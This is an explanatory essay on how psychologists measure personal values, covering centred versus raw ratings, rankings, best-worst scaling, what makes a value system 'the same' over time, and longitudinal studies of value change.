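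Factor analysis is more seriously affected. It is a method for explaining the correlations among many variables by a few hidden influences, or factors. In its usual form it requires a matrix inversion, the counterpart of division for tables of numbers. If scores must sum to zero, anyone who knows nine of them can work out the tenth, and the table of their covariances has no inverse, much as zero has no reciprocal. Statisticians call such a table singular, and Gómez and Carvajal (2012), in *Factor analysis of ipsative data*, explain that the classical procedures cannot be used on it. ("Ipsative" scores are scores relative to the person's own average, and statisticians call the conversion "ipsatization".)

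Raw ratings avoid that difficulty, but Schwartz advises against searching them for factors too. In a passage that Borg and Bardi quote, he argues that the method is unsuited to variables that form a circle and that the first factor it finds reflects only how people use the scale. He suggests that researchers who use it anyway plot the second factor against the third to get a crude picture of the circle.

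### Whether the average rating means anything

Centring makes sense if a person's average rating reflects only how they tend to use the rating scale, but Borg and Bardi doubt that it does. They suggest that people who rate many values highly may be more "value-guided", relying more on principles of any kind to run their lives. Someone who gives every value a low rating may not care much about any of them.

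Their doubt matters because centring discards much of the variation between respondents. Borg and Bardi calculated the first principal component of the ten raw scores, the weighted sum that captures as much of that variation as possible. It accounted for between 27% and 46% of the variation, and its correlation with people's average ratings was at least 0.978 in every sample. Subtracting the average therefore removes nearly all of this component.

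To test whether the average is informative, Borg and Bardi used the 2012 European Social Survey, which covered 54,673 adults in 29 countries. They correlated people's average ratings with their answers to five questions about well-being, such as whether they had a sense of direction in life, and found correlations between 0.14 and 0.24. The correlations with religiousness, attendance at religious services and meeting friends were weaker, at 0.07 to 0.11. Borg and Bardi had expected this because they thought general value-guidedness would matter less there.

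These correlations fit the idea of value-guidedness, but they are small and could also arise if some people favour the upper end of any scale. Such people would tend to report both important values and high well-being. The weaker correlation with religiousness is some evidence against that explanation, since respondents rated religiousness on a similar scale from low to high.

The choice between raw and centred scores changes what a researcher would conclude about particular values. In the same survey, Borg and Bardi found that self-direction correlated with a sense of direction at 0.23 using raw scores and 0.11 using centred ones. The correlation for security went from 0.07 to −0.08, so people who rated security higher were slightly more likely to feel that their lives had direction, but those who rated it higher relative to their other values were slightly less likely to.

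There is also evidence that average ratings contain a good deal of habit. Borg and Bardi cite earlier work, co-authored by Borg, on questionnaires that measure five broad personality traits. Among people with little formal education, raw answers did not show the expected five traits, but the traits appeared clearly after the researchers corrected for each person's average.

A simulation can test whether raw or centred scores come closer to people's true values, because the researcher sets those values. In *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, Rudnev (2020) generated ratings from specific values plus a "common factor" that raises or lowers all of a person's ratings together. Raw scores were biased when the common factor varied a lot compared with the specific values, and when the specific values were negatively correlated with each other. Centring tended to increase the bias when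 the values were positively correlated with each other or with the common factor. In the published version (2021), Rudnev reports that centred scores were more accurate than raw scores whenever the data contained a common factor, except when the values were consistently and positively correlated.

It is hard to tell which of these situations applies to real people. Schwartz's theory holds that opposite values conflict, which would favour centring if people's true priorities for them were negatively correlated. Most raw scores correlate positively, but a common factor affecting all the ratings would produce that pattern even if the underlying values were opposed. Centred scores must have some negative correlations whatever people think. We therefore cannot tell from either kind of score alone how the underlying values are related.

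Rudnev also reviews what the common factor might be: a response style, a wish to look good, an overall level of motivation, or a nuisance to remove before ratings can represent preferences. He finds that none of these has been shown to be its only source, and that they partly overlap with the content of the values. He concludes that no general advice about centring is possible and that researchers need a theory of the common factor for each situation. Borg and Bardi also leave the question open, but they recommend considering the raw data and object to routinely discarding the average.

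### Making respondents choose

Rokeach avoided the problem of rating scales by asking people to rank his values, since nobody can put everything near the top of a ranking. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* (Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach, 1989) used rankings of 18 end states from four national surveys. Supporters of ranking argue that it makes people distinguish between values they consider almost equally important.

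There is some evidence that ratings let people avoid such choices. *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis* examines the answers of 466 American adults in 1980 to questions about the qualities they valued in children. Some respondents rated all the qualities as highly and equally desirable. Without those people, the ratings gave results similar to those that rankings usually give, which the paper takes as a sign that ranking may be the better method. However, the similarity supports ranking only if rankings are the right standard.

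Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, compared how well rankings and ratings predicted attitudes and judgements related to particular values, a standard that did not favour either method. Participants both ranked and rated 42 values, gave their views on 30 controversial issues and judged how acceptable 74 kinds of behaviour were. The comparison used 36 relationships between values and these attitudes or judgements, 18 of which linked honesty to judgements of dishonest behaviour.

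Ratings did better than rankings overall. Maio and colleagues also divided participants into three groups by how many values they had rated differently. Ratings tended to have the advantage in the middle and bottom groups, the people critics of ratings worry about most. Perhaps some people do regard several values as equally important, in which case a ranking forces them to invent differences.

Rankings have the same ambiguity as the woman's centred scores. Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach report that equality fell more than any other value in the American rankings, while other surveys found large increases in antiracist attitudes. Equality's lower rank could mean that Americans cared less about it, or that they cared as much as ever but had become more concerned about other things.

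Some researchers have tried best-worst scaling, a compromise between rating and ranking, in place of Schwartz's rating scale. The respondent sees a few values at a time, such as freedom, social order, wealth and helpfulness, and picks the most and the least important. After many such sets, the researchers score each value by subtracting the number of times she chose it as least important from the number of times she chose it as most important. She does not have to order a long list, and her score does not depend on how she uses a rating scale.

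In each set, one value gains a point and another loses one, so best-worst scores also sum to zero. They reflect the distance between two values only indirectly, when a near tie makes a respondent choose differently from one set to the next. If she always follows the same order, her scores are the same whether her top two values are nearly equal or far apart.

Of these measures, only raw ratings retain any information about how much a person cares overall, and they mix it with the person's answering habits. A researcher who uses one of the others assumes that this overall level does not matter. That is sensible for some purposes. Borg and Bardi mention research on how people's values change relative to each other after a move to another culture. But they argue that for a question about whether life feels meaningful, it may matter that a person considers at least some values very important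 in absolute terms.

Rudnev observes that centring, which subtracts a person's average rating from each of their ratings, is tied to defining values as ordered by importance. If a value's importance is only its importance relative to the person's other values, subtracting the average removes nothing that belongs to the person's values. But centring cannot be evidence for that definition, because it would give the same scores if the definition were wrong. If someone's concern for all ten values faded equally, their centred scores would stay the same, and a study that used only those scores would record no change.

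## Whether a value system is defined by its priorities

A researcher who uses only centred scores in effect treats a value system as a set of priorities and nothing else. There is an argument for doing so:

1. Everyone holds the same basic values.
2. People's value systems nevertheless differ.
3. So what makes one person's value system different from another's is its priorities.
4. So a person whose priorities change comes to have a different value system.

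The first three steps stay close to Schwartz's theory. Schwartz writes in his overview that people's value priorities "characterize them as individuals", but he does not take the fourth step. If the argument is sound, the woman who put safety above freedom after the burglaries now has a different value system.

### Other ways for two value systems to differ

The third step works by elimination. If everyone has the same list of values, and a value system consists only of values and their priorities, then two people's value systems can differ only in their priorities. We could make the second condition true by definition, but then anyone who thinks a value system includes something more could reject the argument by rejecting the definition.

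David McLellan, a doctoral student who worked with Rokeach, proposed in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (1974) that value systems differ in their organisation as well as their order, for example in how far a person differentiates between values and how unified the whole system is. He measured this organisation only indirectly, by giving 300 college students a test by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg that sorts people into levels of moral reasoning. He used each student's level as a general indicator of how the student organised ideas.

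Students at the highest level of reasoning had the most stable value rankings, and their ranking of equality predicted their racial attitudes significantly better than it did for other students. If two students at different levels both ranked equality third, a researcher could therefore infer more about the attitudes of one than of the other. McLellan's explanation is that a person's level of reasoning affects how closely their values and attitudes are connected. Another possibility is that the more advanced reasoners read the questionnaires more carefully, which would also make their answers more stable and more consistent with each other.

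The third step also depends on how finely we divide the values. Schwartz's benevolence score averages ratings of specific values that include honesty and loyalty. Suppose one person rates honesty 7 and loyalty 3, a second person does the reverse, and they agree about everything else. They have the same priorities among the ten basic values, but they may well disagree about whether to lie for a friend. The step still holds if we compare their ratings of all the specific values, because their priorities then differ.

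People who share a list of values must also mean the same things by them. If one person took "security" to mean a locked door and another took it to mean inner peace, their ratings would measure different values. Schwartz (1996), in *Value Priorities and Behavior*, treats the nearly universal circular arrangement of values as evidence that each value means much the same thing in the vast majority of samples. He says this similarity makes it possible to interpret differences in importance.

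### Whether the order belongs to the person or to the values

The second step treats priorities as facts about people, which can differ from person to person. The German philosopher Max Scheler thought that values had an order of their own. As Steinert describes his view, this order is universal and unchanging, and it has four levels. Sensual values, such as agreeableness, are at the bottom. Above them are vital values, which concern whether something promotes life, then mental values such as beauty and right, and finally the values of the holy.

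Scheler's reasons concern the values themselves. A beautiful painting endures, while the pleasure of food soon passes. Food also keeps its sensual value when divided into portions, whereas a painting cut in half loses its beauty. On this view, it would be natural to say that a man who comes to prefer good dinners to good paintings has lost sight of the true order, which has not changed.

The German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband held that value consists in a relation to a mind that appreciates it, so without will and feeling there would be no value. On this view, a value is harder to separate from the weight someone gives it, because appreciating a thing is part of what makes it valuable.

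In Schwartz's theory, the goals that define the ten values are the same for everyone, as in Scheler, but their importance depends on the person, as Windelband's view would suggest. Schwartz describes how people order their values without claiming that any order is correct, so the second step is justified within psychology. Someone who accepted Scheler's view could still agree that people's rankings differ, but would probably call the differences errors about values rather than different value systems.

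### One person at two times

Even if two people's value systems can differ only in their priorities, the fourth step does not follow. A feature that distinguishes two things may change in one of them without making it a different thing. Two towns may differ mainly in population, but a town whose population doubles is still the same town.

The phrase "the same value system" can refer to a pattern that several people share or to something that belongs to one person and has a history. "The same car" is ambiguous in a similar way. Two neighbours who own identical blue hatchbacks have the same car in the first sense but not in the second. If one of them has hers repainted red, it no longer matches her neighbour's, but it is still the car she bought.

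The fourth step is true of value systems as patterns. The woman's present pattern differs from the one she had before the burglaries, and she may now have more in common with a cautious friend than with her former self. The step is not true of value systems as things with a history, because the burglaries changed a system she already had.

Rokeach's students used the second sense. Hollen's master's thesis, *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*, which Rokeach supervised in 1967, describes change in a value system as the difference between "the state of the entire system" at two different times. By this description, a new ranking is a new state of the same system. McLellan similarly describes an earlier experiment by Rokeach as a way of getting students to reorganise their values.

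Rokeach also called values "relatively stable", and Bardi and Goodwin point out in *The Dual Route to Value Change* that "relatively" implies that values can change. If a value system were defined by the exact order of its values, it could not be relatively stable, because it would cease to exist as soon as any two values changed places.

Both senses are useful. Someone predicting the woman's choices from a questionnaire she filled in years ago needs to know whether her pattern is still the same, while someone trying to understand why she now avoids the streets she used to walk at night needs to follow one system through its changes.

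### A change in one value and a change in the system

The term "value change" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a single value or to the whole system. Bardi and Goodwin define it as a change in the importance of a value, which appears in how people rate or rank it. They include temporary changes, such as a response to an experiment. The glossary entry *value change* from IPBES, an intergovernmental body concerned with biodiversity, covers changes in both people's values and their "prioritization".

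If the woman reads about a break-in over breakfast, rates security one point higher than the day before, and returns to her usual rating by evening, her values have changed by Bardi and Goodwin's definition. But a change that brief would not give her a new value system in Rokeach's sense.

Hollen called the constancy of one value over time "value stability" and the constancy of the whole system "value system stability." He assumed that the values in a system depend on each other, so that a change in one affects others. A value system can change while people's attachment to one of its values stays the same. This happened if equality fell in the American rankings only because people had become more concerned about other things.

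### The argument from function

Another argument for defining value systems by their priorities is based on how values guide action. In his 1996 chapter, Schwartz criticises researchers who relate one value at a time to behaviour, for instance equality to civil rights, because in his theory trade-offs among several values guide people. He adds that values may play little part in behaviour unless they conflict, since habit may be enough to produce an action that serves one value and harms no other that the person cherishes.

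If Schwartz is right, the list of values explains few choices without the priorities. Two people who both care about freedom and safety may behave alike as long as they can have both. Differences in their priorities affect what they do only when they have to give up some of one for the other. According to the argument from function, a value system is whatever guides such choices, so someone whose priorities have changed has a different value system.

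Schwartz describes an experiment that he carried out with Liron Natan and Gary Bornstein to test how priorities relate to a choice. Ninety students at the Hebrew University rated the 56 items of his survey. Each student then chose how to allocate money to themselves and to an unidentified member of their group, knowing that the other student would make the same kind of choice. There were three options:

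- 2.5 shekels for oneself and 2 for the other student, which was the cooperative choice.
- 2.5 shekels for oneself and nothing for the other, which gave the largest advantage over the other student.
- 3 shekels for oneself and 1 for the other, which gave the most money to oneself.

Cooperating meant giving up half a shekel so that the other student would receive the maximum. Students who valued benevolence more were more likely to cooperate (r = 0.38), and those who valued power more were less likely to (r = −0.37). Self-direction, stimulation, security and tradition had correlations close to zero, as Schwartz had predicted. He adjusted for each student's average rating, so these correlations reflect how important each value was relative to the student's other values.

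The six values that Schwartz expected to be relevant accounted for 28% of the variation in whether students cooperated. Benevolence alone would account for about 14%, the square of its correlation with cooperation. With only 90 students, adding five irrelevant predictors would raise the figure by about five percentage points by chance, so most of the increase probably reflects a real contribution from the other values. This supports Schwartz's claim that several values bear on a choice together. But more than two-thirds of the variation remains unexplained, and the study compared different students on one occasion, so it does not establish that a student would choose differently if their priorities changed.

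Even if priorities guide action in the way Schwartz describes, the argument from function has the same gap as the fourth step, because a difference in what a system does may only mean that the system is in a different state. Turning a thermostat from 18 to 21 degrees changes when the heating comes on, but the house still has the same thermostat. Priorities also could not guide anyone without the goals they apply to. Knowing that one thing matters twice as much as another is useless without knowing what the two things are.

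The argument does support the narrower conclusion that some changes in priorities matter more than others. Conformity and tradition usually favour the same actions, so swapping them in someone's ranking would change few of that person's choices. Security and self-direction often favour different actions, as when someone decides whether to leave a steady job to work independently, so swapping them might change many choices. A rank correlation between the old and new rankings would be the same for both swaps if the values moved the same number of places.

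A person's choices can also change without any change in priorities. Schwartz observed in 1994 that people are usually only loosely aware of possible contradictions between their values when they choose. They may avoid comparing two values by seeing one as more relevant to the matter at hand. The woman might stay home at night because, since the burglaries, she notices risks she used to overlook. Safety would then matter to her as much as before, but she would see it as relevant to more of her choices.

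### A long series of small swaps

Anyone who thinks a large change of priorities produces a different value system has to decide whether small changes do too. Suppose a student ranks Schwartz's ten values with benevolence first and power last, and each year two adjacent values in her ranking swap places. Reversing the whole order takes 45 swaps, one for each pair of values, so she could rank power first and benevolence last by her mid-sixties.

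Each year's ranking has a rank correlation of 0.99 with the previous year's. If one small swap leaves her value system the same, then her system in the second year is the same as in the first, her system in the third is the same as in the second, and so on. Because identity is transitive, she would have the same value system at the end as at the start. But the rank correlation between her first and last rankings is −1, the lowest possible.

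We could avoid this conclusion by saying that even the smallest swap produces a new value system, in which case she would have had 46 of them. But people's rankings vary even when nothing important has happened to them. Hollen asked psychology students to rank Rokeach's values twice, seven weeks apart, and found that the values in the middle of a student's ranking were less stable than those at the very top or bottom. He attributed the variation in stability mainly to the ranking scales and only slightly to the students. Under this rule, many of the students would have acquired new value systems within seven weeks, mostly because the scales were unreliable.

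Any limit on how much two rankings can differ and still belong to the same value system, such as a minimum correlation of 0.80, is arbitrary and produces inconsistent results. The student's ranking at 30 might be close enough to her rankings at 20 and 40, even though those two are too far apart from each other. Whether she had kept her value system would then depend on which two ages someone compared.

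The difficulty disappears if we distinguish the two senses of "the same value system." She has had one value system in the historical sense, because each state developed out of the one before. Whether her pattern is the same at 65 as at 20 is a separate question, which we can answer by comparing the two rankings. The last ranking need not resemble the first, even if each step between them was small.

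### Four standards for sameness

Someone might use at least four standards to judge whether a value system is still the same. The table applies each one to the woman, using her invented scores from before and after the burglaries, and to the student whose ranking reversed.

| Standard | Condition for having the same value system | The woman | The student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same list | The person still has the same ten values | Same | Same |
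| Same circle | The same values still support and oppose each other | Same | Same |
| Same priorities | The order of the values and the distances between them are unchanged | Different | Different |
| Degree of similarity | None, because sameness comes in degrees | Very similar (correlation 0.99) | Opposite (rank correlation −1) |

The list is a reasonable standard for some purposes. If the woman argues with a friend who puts freedom first, it matters that they both value freedom and safety, because each can then give reasons the other will recognise. But if the list were the only standard, nearly everyone would have the same value system, and the second step of the argument would be false.

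The circle has the same limitation, since it appears in nearly all populations. It is more useful as a test of whether the values have kept their meaning. If someone's ratings of security and stimulation began to rise and fall together, we would have reason to suspect that the person now understood one of them differently. There is some evidence that this rarely happens. *The Structure of Value Change* reports that when people's values change, compatible values become more important together and conflicting values become less important. Such changes alter a person's priorities but preserve the circle.

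Defining a value system by its priorities fits Schwartz's statement that priorities characterise people as individuals. Applied strictly, however, this definition would count almost any difference between two sets of questionnaire answers as a change of value system, even a difference caused by measurement error.

Treating similarity as a matter of degree avoids that problem, and it has a precedent in the first psychological theory of values. In 1931, Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon published a questionnaire that measured the relative strength of six value orientations, such as the theoretical, which concerns the discovery of truth, and the political, which concerns power. They took the six from the philosopher Eduard Spranger, who had used them to describe six types of personality. Steinert explains that these were ideal types and that a real person was often a mixture. On this view, a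 scholar who gradually becomes more interested in power moves from one mixture to another, with no definite point at which the scholar changes type.

The drawback is that measuring how similar two value systems are does not establish whether they are the same, which people sometimes need to know. Interpreting the measurement also requires a baseline. Because of the common ranking, the average priorities of two unrelated groups may already correlate highly, so a high correlation between two surveys of one group does not by itself mean that little has changed. The result also depends on the measure used, and some measures can miss a large change completely.

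### When the distances halve

Suppose that there are no burglaries, but over a long period all the woman's values come to seem more equally important to her. Her average rating stays at 4.30, but each value's rating moves halfway towards it. The table shows four of the ten values.

| Value | Rating before | Rating after | Centred score before | Centred score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.50 | 4.90 | +1.20 | +0.60 |
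| Self-direction | 5.00 | 4.65 | +0.70 | +0.35 |
| Security | 4.80 | 4.55 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Power | 2.80 | 3.55 | −1.50 | −0.75 |

Her ten values are still in the same order, so if order alone defined a value system, hers would be unchanged. But her choices may change. Suppose, as a simple version of Schwartz's idea of a trade-off, that a value's influence on a choice is its importance multiplied by how much the choice would affect it. She now has a job that helps people she knows, and someone offers her one that would give her more authority.

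Before the change, benevolence counts for about twice as much as power (5.50 / 2.80 ≈ 1.96), so she would leave only if the new job advanced power about twice as much as leaving set back benevolence. After the change, the ratio is about 1.4 (4.90 / 3.55). If the gain in power were 1.6 times the loss in benevolence, she would have refused the job before but would accept it now.

The exact ratios assume that a rating of zero would mean no importance, although the questionnaire's lowest answer is 1. If 1 meant no importance, the ratios would be 2.5 and about 1.5, and the same offer would still change her decision. If her centred scores were the weights, however, no choice that depended on these values alone would change, because all the scores have halved and so both sides of every comparison between options would also halve. But a centred score of zero means only that a value is of average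 importance to her. Using centred scores as weights would imply that such a value had no influence on her, and that power counted against an action whenever she rated power below average.

Halving the distances matters even on that assumption. When a person's values favour one option by half as much as before, other influences on the choice, such as money, tiredness and the opinions of friends, can more easily outweigh them.

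Neither the rank correlation nor the ordinary correlation between her two profiles would show the change. Both are 1 because neither is affected when all the gaps between values shrink in the same proportion. Dividing each person's scores by their spread, the correction Schwartz opposes, would also remove the change.

Straight-line distance does detect it. This is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two centred scores for each value. Across all ten values it is 1.31, compared with 0.47 for the change in her scores after the burglaries. By this measure, her priorities changed almost three times as much in the period when her ranking stayed the same as they did after the burglaries.

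As with any ratings, hers may have moved towards the middle only because she became reluctant to use the ends of the scale, while her priorities stayed the same.

### When a person comes to oppose a value

The changes discussed so far are in how much someone cares about a value. On the Schwartz Value Survey, people can also reject a value by rating it −1. Schwartz gave this as one reason for using ratings instead of rankings. People in one culture may reject a goal that people in another consider desirable, and a ranking cannot show this, since some value has to come last whether or not anyone rejects it.

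Three people could rank their values identically, with power last, but rate power 1, 0 and −1. Each has the chance to chair a committee without giving up anything else they care about. The first would probably accept, because a little power is better than none. The second would have no reason to accept or refuse. The third would refuse, because having power over others goes against her values, so for her the prospect of power is a reason against an action.

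Centred scores do not show the difference either. Suppose someone's rating of power falls by two points and the other nine ratings stay the same. If each value counts equally towards the average, the centred score for power falls by 1.8 and the others rise by 0.2. The changes are the same whether the rating fell from 3 to 1, which leaves power as a minor goal, or from 1 to −1, which turns it into something to avoid.

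This is a problem for the first step of the argument, that everyone holds the same basic values. Schwartz defines values as desirable goals, so power is not a value of someone who opposes it, and if she used to want it, she has lost a value. Schwartz claims that people in all cultures *recognise* the ten values, and she does recognise power, since she could not reject it otherwise. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that everyone holds all ten. If two people can recognise the same ten goals and disagree about whether one of them is worth pursuing, their value systems can differ in which values they contain as well as in how they rank them.

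Opposing a value differs from giving it very low importance in direction as well as amount. A value's importance reaches zero when it no longer counts in favour of anything, and below that point it counts against. One reply is that opposition is just very low importance, as a temperature below zero is still a temperature, and the survey's scale encourages this view by putting −1 directly below 0. But zero on the Celsius scale is a convention, while zero importance marks a change of direction.

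Surveys often miss this change because they average several items. Schwartz measures power by ratings of social power, authority and wealth. Someone who rates the first two at −1 and wealth at 5 has an average of 1, which looks like weak support for power, although she opposes two of its three components. The portrait questionnaires have no rating for opposition. Their lowest answer, "not like me at all", fits both a person who has never thought much about being rich and one who believes that nobody should be, so someone who moved from the first view to the second would give the same answer.

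## How people's priorities change and what psychologists count as change

Psychologists who study changing values need a rule for what counts as a change, even if nobody has settled when a value system stops being the same one. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) gives the field's working definition of value change as a change in the importance that people give to one or more values, in mean level, rank order or both. Researchers usually look for it by giving people the same questionnaire twice. By this definition, the woman who put safety above freedom has changed her values.

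Mean level and rank order are separate measurements, and psychologists use two others as well:

- Mean-level change is a change in the average importance of a value across a group.
- Rank-order stability is the extent to which people keep their places relative to each other on one value. The order here runs from the person who cares most about security, say, to the person who cares least. It is not one person's ranking of the ten values. Researchers measure it by correlating everyone's scores for that value on the two occasions.
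- Profile stability is the similarity between one person's full set of scores on the two occasions.
- Structural stability is the extent to which the values still form the same circle.

The table shows how these can differ, using invented scores for the woman and two neighbours. All three people's self-direction scores stay at 5.0.

| | Self-direction | Security before | Security after, if everyone's rises | Security after, if two people trade scores |
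|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Neighbour A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Neighbour B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Average | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

If everyone's security score rises by half a point, the average rises too, but the woman still has the highest score and neighbour B the lowest, so rank-order stability is perfect. The circle of values also stays the same, because the correlations between values don't change. Only the woman's ranking of her values changes, because security overtakes self-direction for her alone. If she and neighbour B instead trade security scores, the average stays the same and the order of the three people reverses, but all three still put self-direction first.

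Bardi and Goodwin warn that the correlation between people's scores on two occasions depends partly on how consistently a questionnaire measures each value, so a low correlation doesn't always mean that people changed. In Schwartz's original survey, the universalism items correlate with each other more strongly than the tradition items do, so universalism can look more stable even if people's concern for both values is equally steady.

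### Values that move together

*The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* provides the most direct evidence on how a whole set of priorities changes. Bardi, Lee and colleagues surveyed four groups of people twice. The table gives every statistically significant change in a value's average and the range of correlations between the two surveys. These correlations measure rank-order stability.

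| Respondents | Interval | Questionnaire | Correlations | Changes in average importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 811 pupils, average age 15, at seven schools in Germany and one in the Czech Republic | 9 months | Portrait Values Questionnaire, 40 items | 0.58 to 0.68 | Power +0.19, achievement +0.10, self-direction +0.04, benevolence −0.08, universalism −0.09 |
| 129 students at the University of Kent | 1 year | Schwartz Value Survey | 0.50 to 0.70 | Power +0.23, benevolence −0.11 |
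| 119 students at the University of Kent | 3 months | Schwartz Value Survey | 0.48 to 0.76 | Power +0.19, universalism +0.10 |
| 135 Australian adults aged 18 to 67 | 2 years | Best-worst choices | 0.26 to 0.58 | Hedonism +0.21 |

The changes in the averages are small. The largest is the Australians' rise in hedonism, at 0.23 standard deviations, and all the others are below 0.2. Individual scores changed much more than the averages. The pupils' average for benevolence fell by 0.08, but a typical pupil's score moved up or down by 0.46. Much of that movement is probably noise, since the pupils' correlations over nine months are only a little lower than those Schwartz found among German students over six weeks.

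Bardi and colleagues tested whether changes in individuals' values followed a pattern. They subtracted each person's first score for a value from the second, correlated the ten differences across people, and mapped the differences. If values change independently, the map should have no particular order. If the conflicts between values also govern how they change, the differences should form Schwartz's circle, with change in power close to change in achievement and far from change in universalism.

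All four maps resembled the circle. The pupils' map differed from it only by two swaps between neighbours, while each of the other three had one swap and one larger departure. In the one-year Kent study, changes in achievement fell near the middle of the map, unrelated to either axis. In the three-month study, students who came to care more about stimulation tended to care less about hedonism, its neighbour (r = −0.26). Among the Australians, changes in the social part of universalism, which covers equality, peace and social justice, went with changes in security.

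In a second analysis, Bardi and colleagues mapped the changes in each person's ranking of the values, once without restrictions and once with the values forced into Schwartz's four broader groups. They compared the fit of the two maps using stress, for which 0.10 counts as good and 0.20 as fair. Forcing the groups raised stress from 0.068 to 0.074 among the pupils, from 0.17 to 0.19 in the one-year Kent study and from 0.09 to 0.12 among the Australians. In the three-month study it rose from 0.15 to 0.23, so the evidence for an orderly change is weakest over the shortest interval. Perhaps the rest of a person's values take time to adjust to a change in one of them, though with only 119 students the difference could also be chance.

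Bardi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the discomfort of holding conflicting priorities. Suppose an employee has recently come to care more about both conformity and self-direction, and her manager asks her to do something she objects to. She will want both to comply and to refuse, and she will feel the same conflict each time she gets such a request. She would have similar trouble if conformity became more important to her and security less important, because the two values usually favour the same response. One such conflict may not bother her enough to change her priorities, but after many she is likely to give one of the values less priority.

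If this is right, people cannot easily rearrange their priorities in just any way. Someone who comes to value security more will tend to care somewhat more about conformity and less about self-direction and stimulation. The scores invented for the woman after the burglaries, in which security gained on all nine other values equally, would be unusual in real life.

The constraint is loose, however. The two main dimensions accounted for 36% of the variation in the pupils' changes and 33% to 36% in the other studies, so most of the change in people's scores follows neither dimension. Even if the ten values changed independently, two dimensions would account for about 20%, and somewhat more in samples of little over a hundred people. In three of the four studies, universalism and benevolence also swapped places, because people who came to care more about universalism tended to care less about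 self-direction, its neighbour on the other side. Bardi and colleagues suggest that someone newly concerned about equality or the environment first notices how much personal convenience they will have to give up.

### How much of the pattern comes from centring

Three of the four studies used centred scores, in which a rise in one value forces others to fall, whether or not the person feels any conflict.

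If people's concern for each of the ten values changed independently and by similar amounts, the changes in any two values would correlate at −1/9 after centring, as derived earlier for centred scores. This correlation would be the same for neighbours and opposites, so a map of the changes would not show the values in a circle. Centring can therefore explain why some values fall when one rises, but not why the opposing ones fall most. It also lowers the correlations between neighbours, which makes their tendency to rise together harder to detect.

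Centring may still exaggerate the opposition. If changes in people's concern for power and universalism were unrelated, centring could make them look mildly opposed. Bardi and colleagues ran a circle-fitting program on both centred and uncentred changes and call the results promising, but with the three smaller samples the program produced errors they could not resolve. They also point out that centring does not affect changes in people's rankings, but rankings are also relative, as are the best-worst choices in the Australian study. The published maps are therefore good evidence about which values move together, but weaker evidence about whether people who come to care more about one value also come to care less about its opposite in absolute terms.

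### What sets a change off

Bardi and Goodwin treat values as part of people's mental schemas, the organised sets of associations through which they interpret events. Schemas resist change because people remember what fits them and tend to forget or reinterpret what does not. Most people also rarely think hard about their values. Something in the environment usually has to start a change, and Bardi and Goodwin describe two ways this can happen.

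On the automatic route to value change, a cue brings a value to mind without the person noticing. In one example, a newcomer from a collectivist culture gets an invitation to a spa from her flatmate. Because the flatmate speaks the local language, the invitation makes the newcomer think of pleasure and not of the cost, which she might have considered at home. On the effortful route, something makes a person reconsider a value. Asking people to give reasons for their values can be enough to change those values, but people who already have good reasons for a value tend to keep it.

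A single event usually changes a person's values only temporarily, because the old schema takes over again once the event has passed. Lasting change usually requires repetition, as when an immigrant hears the new language every day or a person's job keeps forcing them to answer the same moral question. Occasionally one episode is enough, if the person thinks it through and connects it to many parts of life.

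Bardi and Goodwin identify five things that encourage change: priming (cues such as the flatmate's language), adaptation to new circumstances, identification with a new group, the wish to be consistent, and direct persuasion. They think persuasion accounts for little of the change, since people resist attempts to alter something so central to how they see themselves. They cite some long-term evidence for adaptation from a study in which employees whose jobs required independent work had become more self-directed ten years later.

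People usually adapt by caring less about what they cannot have and more about what their surroundings reward. Security is an exception, because people who lack it tend to want it more. Finnish researchers compared matched groups of pupils and students before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Security had become more important and stimulation less, as the circle predicts, but security later returned to its earlier level of importance. The woman's reaction to the burglaries is the kind of change the theory predicts, and the Finnish results suggest that it might fade if the burglaries stopped.

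Bardi and colleagues tested the idea of adaptation on the Australian adults by asking which of 33 life events they had experienced between the two surveys. Each event was worth from 20 points, for a change of school, to 100, for the death of a spouse. People with more points had changed more overall (r = 0.25), while age was more weakly related to change (r = −0.15). Together, points and age explained about 8% of the variation in how much people changed. Tradition was the only value for which points predicted the amount of change, and some people had become more traditional while others had become less so. The points therefore roughly predicted how much someone's priorities would change, but not in which direction.

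### Panels that follow people for decades

Two surveys a year or two apart show little about how values change over a lifetime. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. The panel had answered Rokeach's items, so the researchers sorted these into nine of Schwartz's values, leaving out tradition, and centred the scores. They reported each kind of stability separately. In the table, profile stability is the average rank correlation between a person's 2008 and 2020 profiles, and rank-order stability is the average across the nine values.

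| Generation | People | Average age in 2008 | Profile stability | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent generation | 285 | 68 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Baby boomers | 865 | 54 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Generation X | 343 | 37 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Millennials | 106 | 21 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The youngest group changed most by both measures. Individuals also varied widely. The median correlation between a person's two profiles was 0.70, a quarter of people were below 0.47, and the lowest correlation was −0.97, an almost complete reversal. That person's priorities may have changed dramatically, or the person may have misread the answer scale on one occasion. Some of the similarity between a person's two profiles also comes from the ranking of values that people have in common.

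The rank-order correlations averaged 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, 0.53 between 2017 and 2020, and 0.44 across the whole twelve years. If people's values had drifted steadily, the correlation would have fallen much further over three years than over one. Most of the gap between 0.53 and 1 is therefore probably measurement error or short-lived fluctuation. If nobody's values really changed in the first year, and this noise lowered the twelve-year correlation in the same proportion, that correlation would be about 0.83 without it (0.44 / 0.53). It would be lower if some people's values did change in that year.

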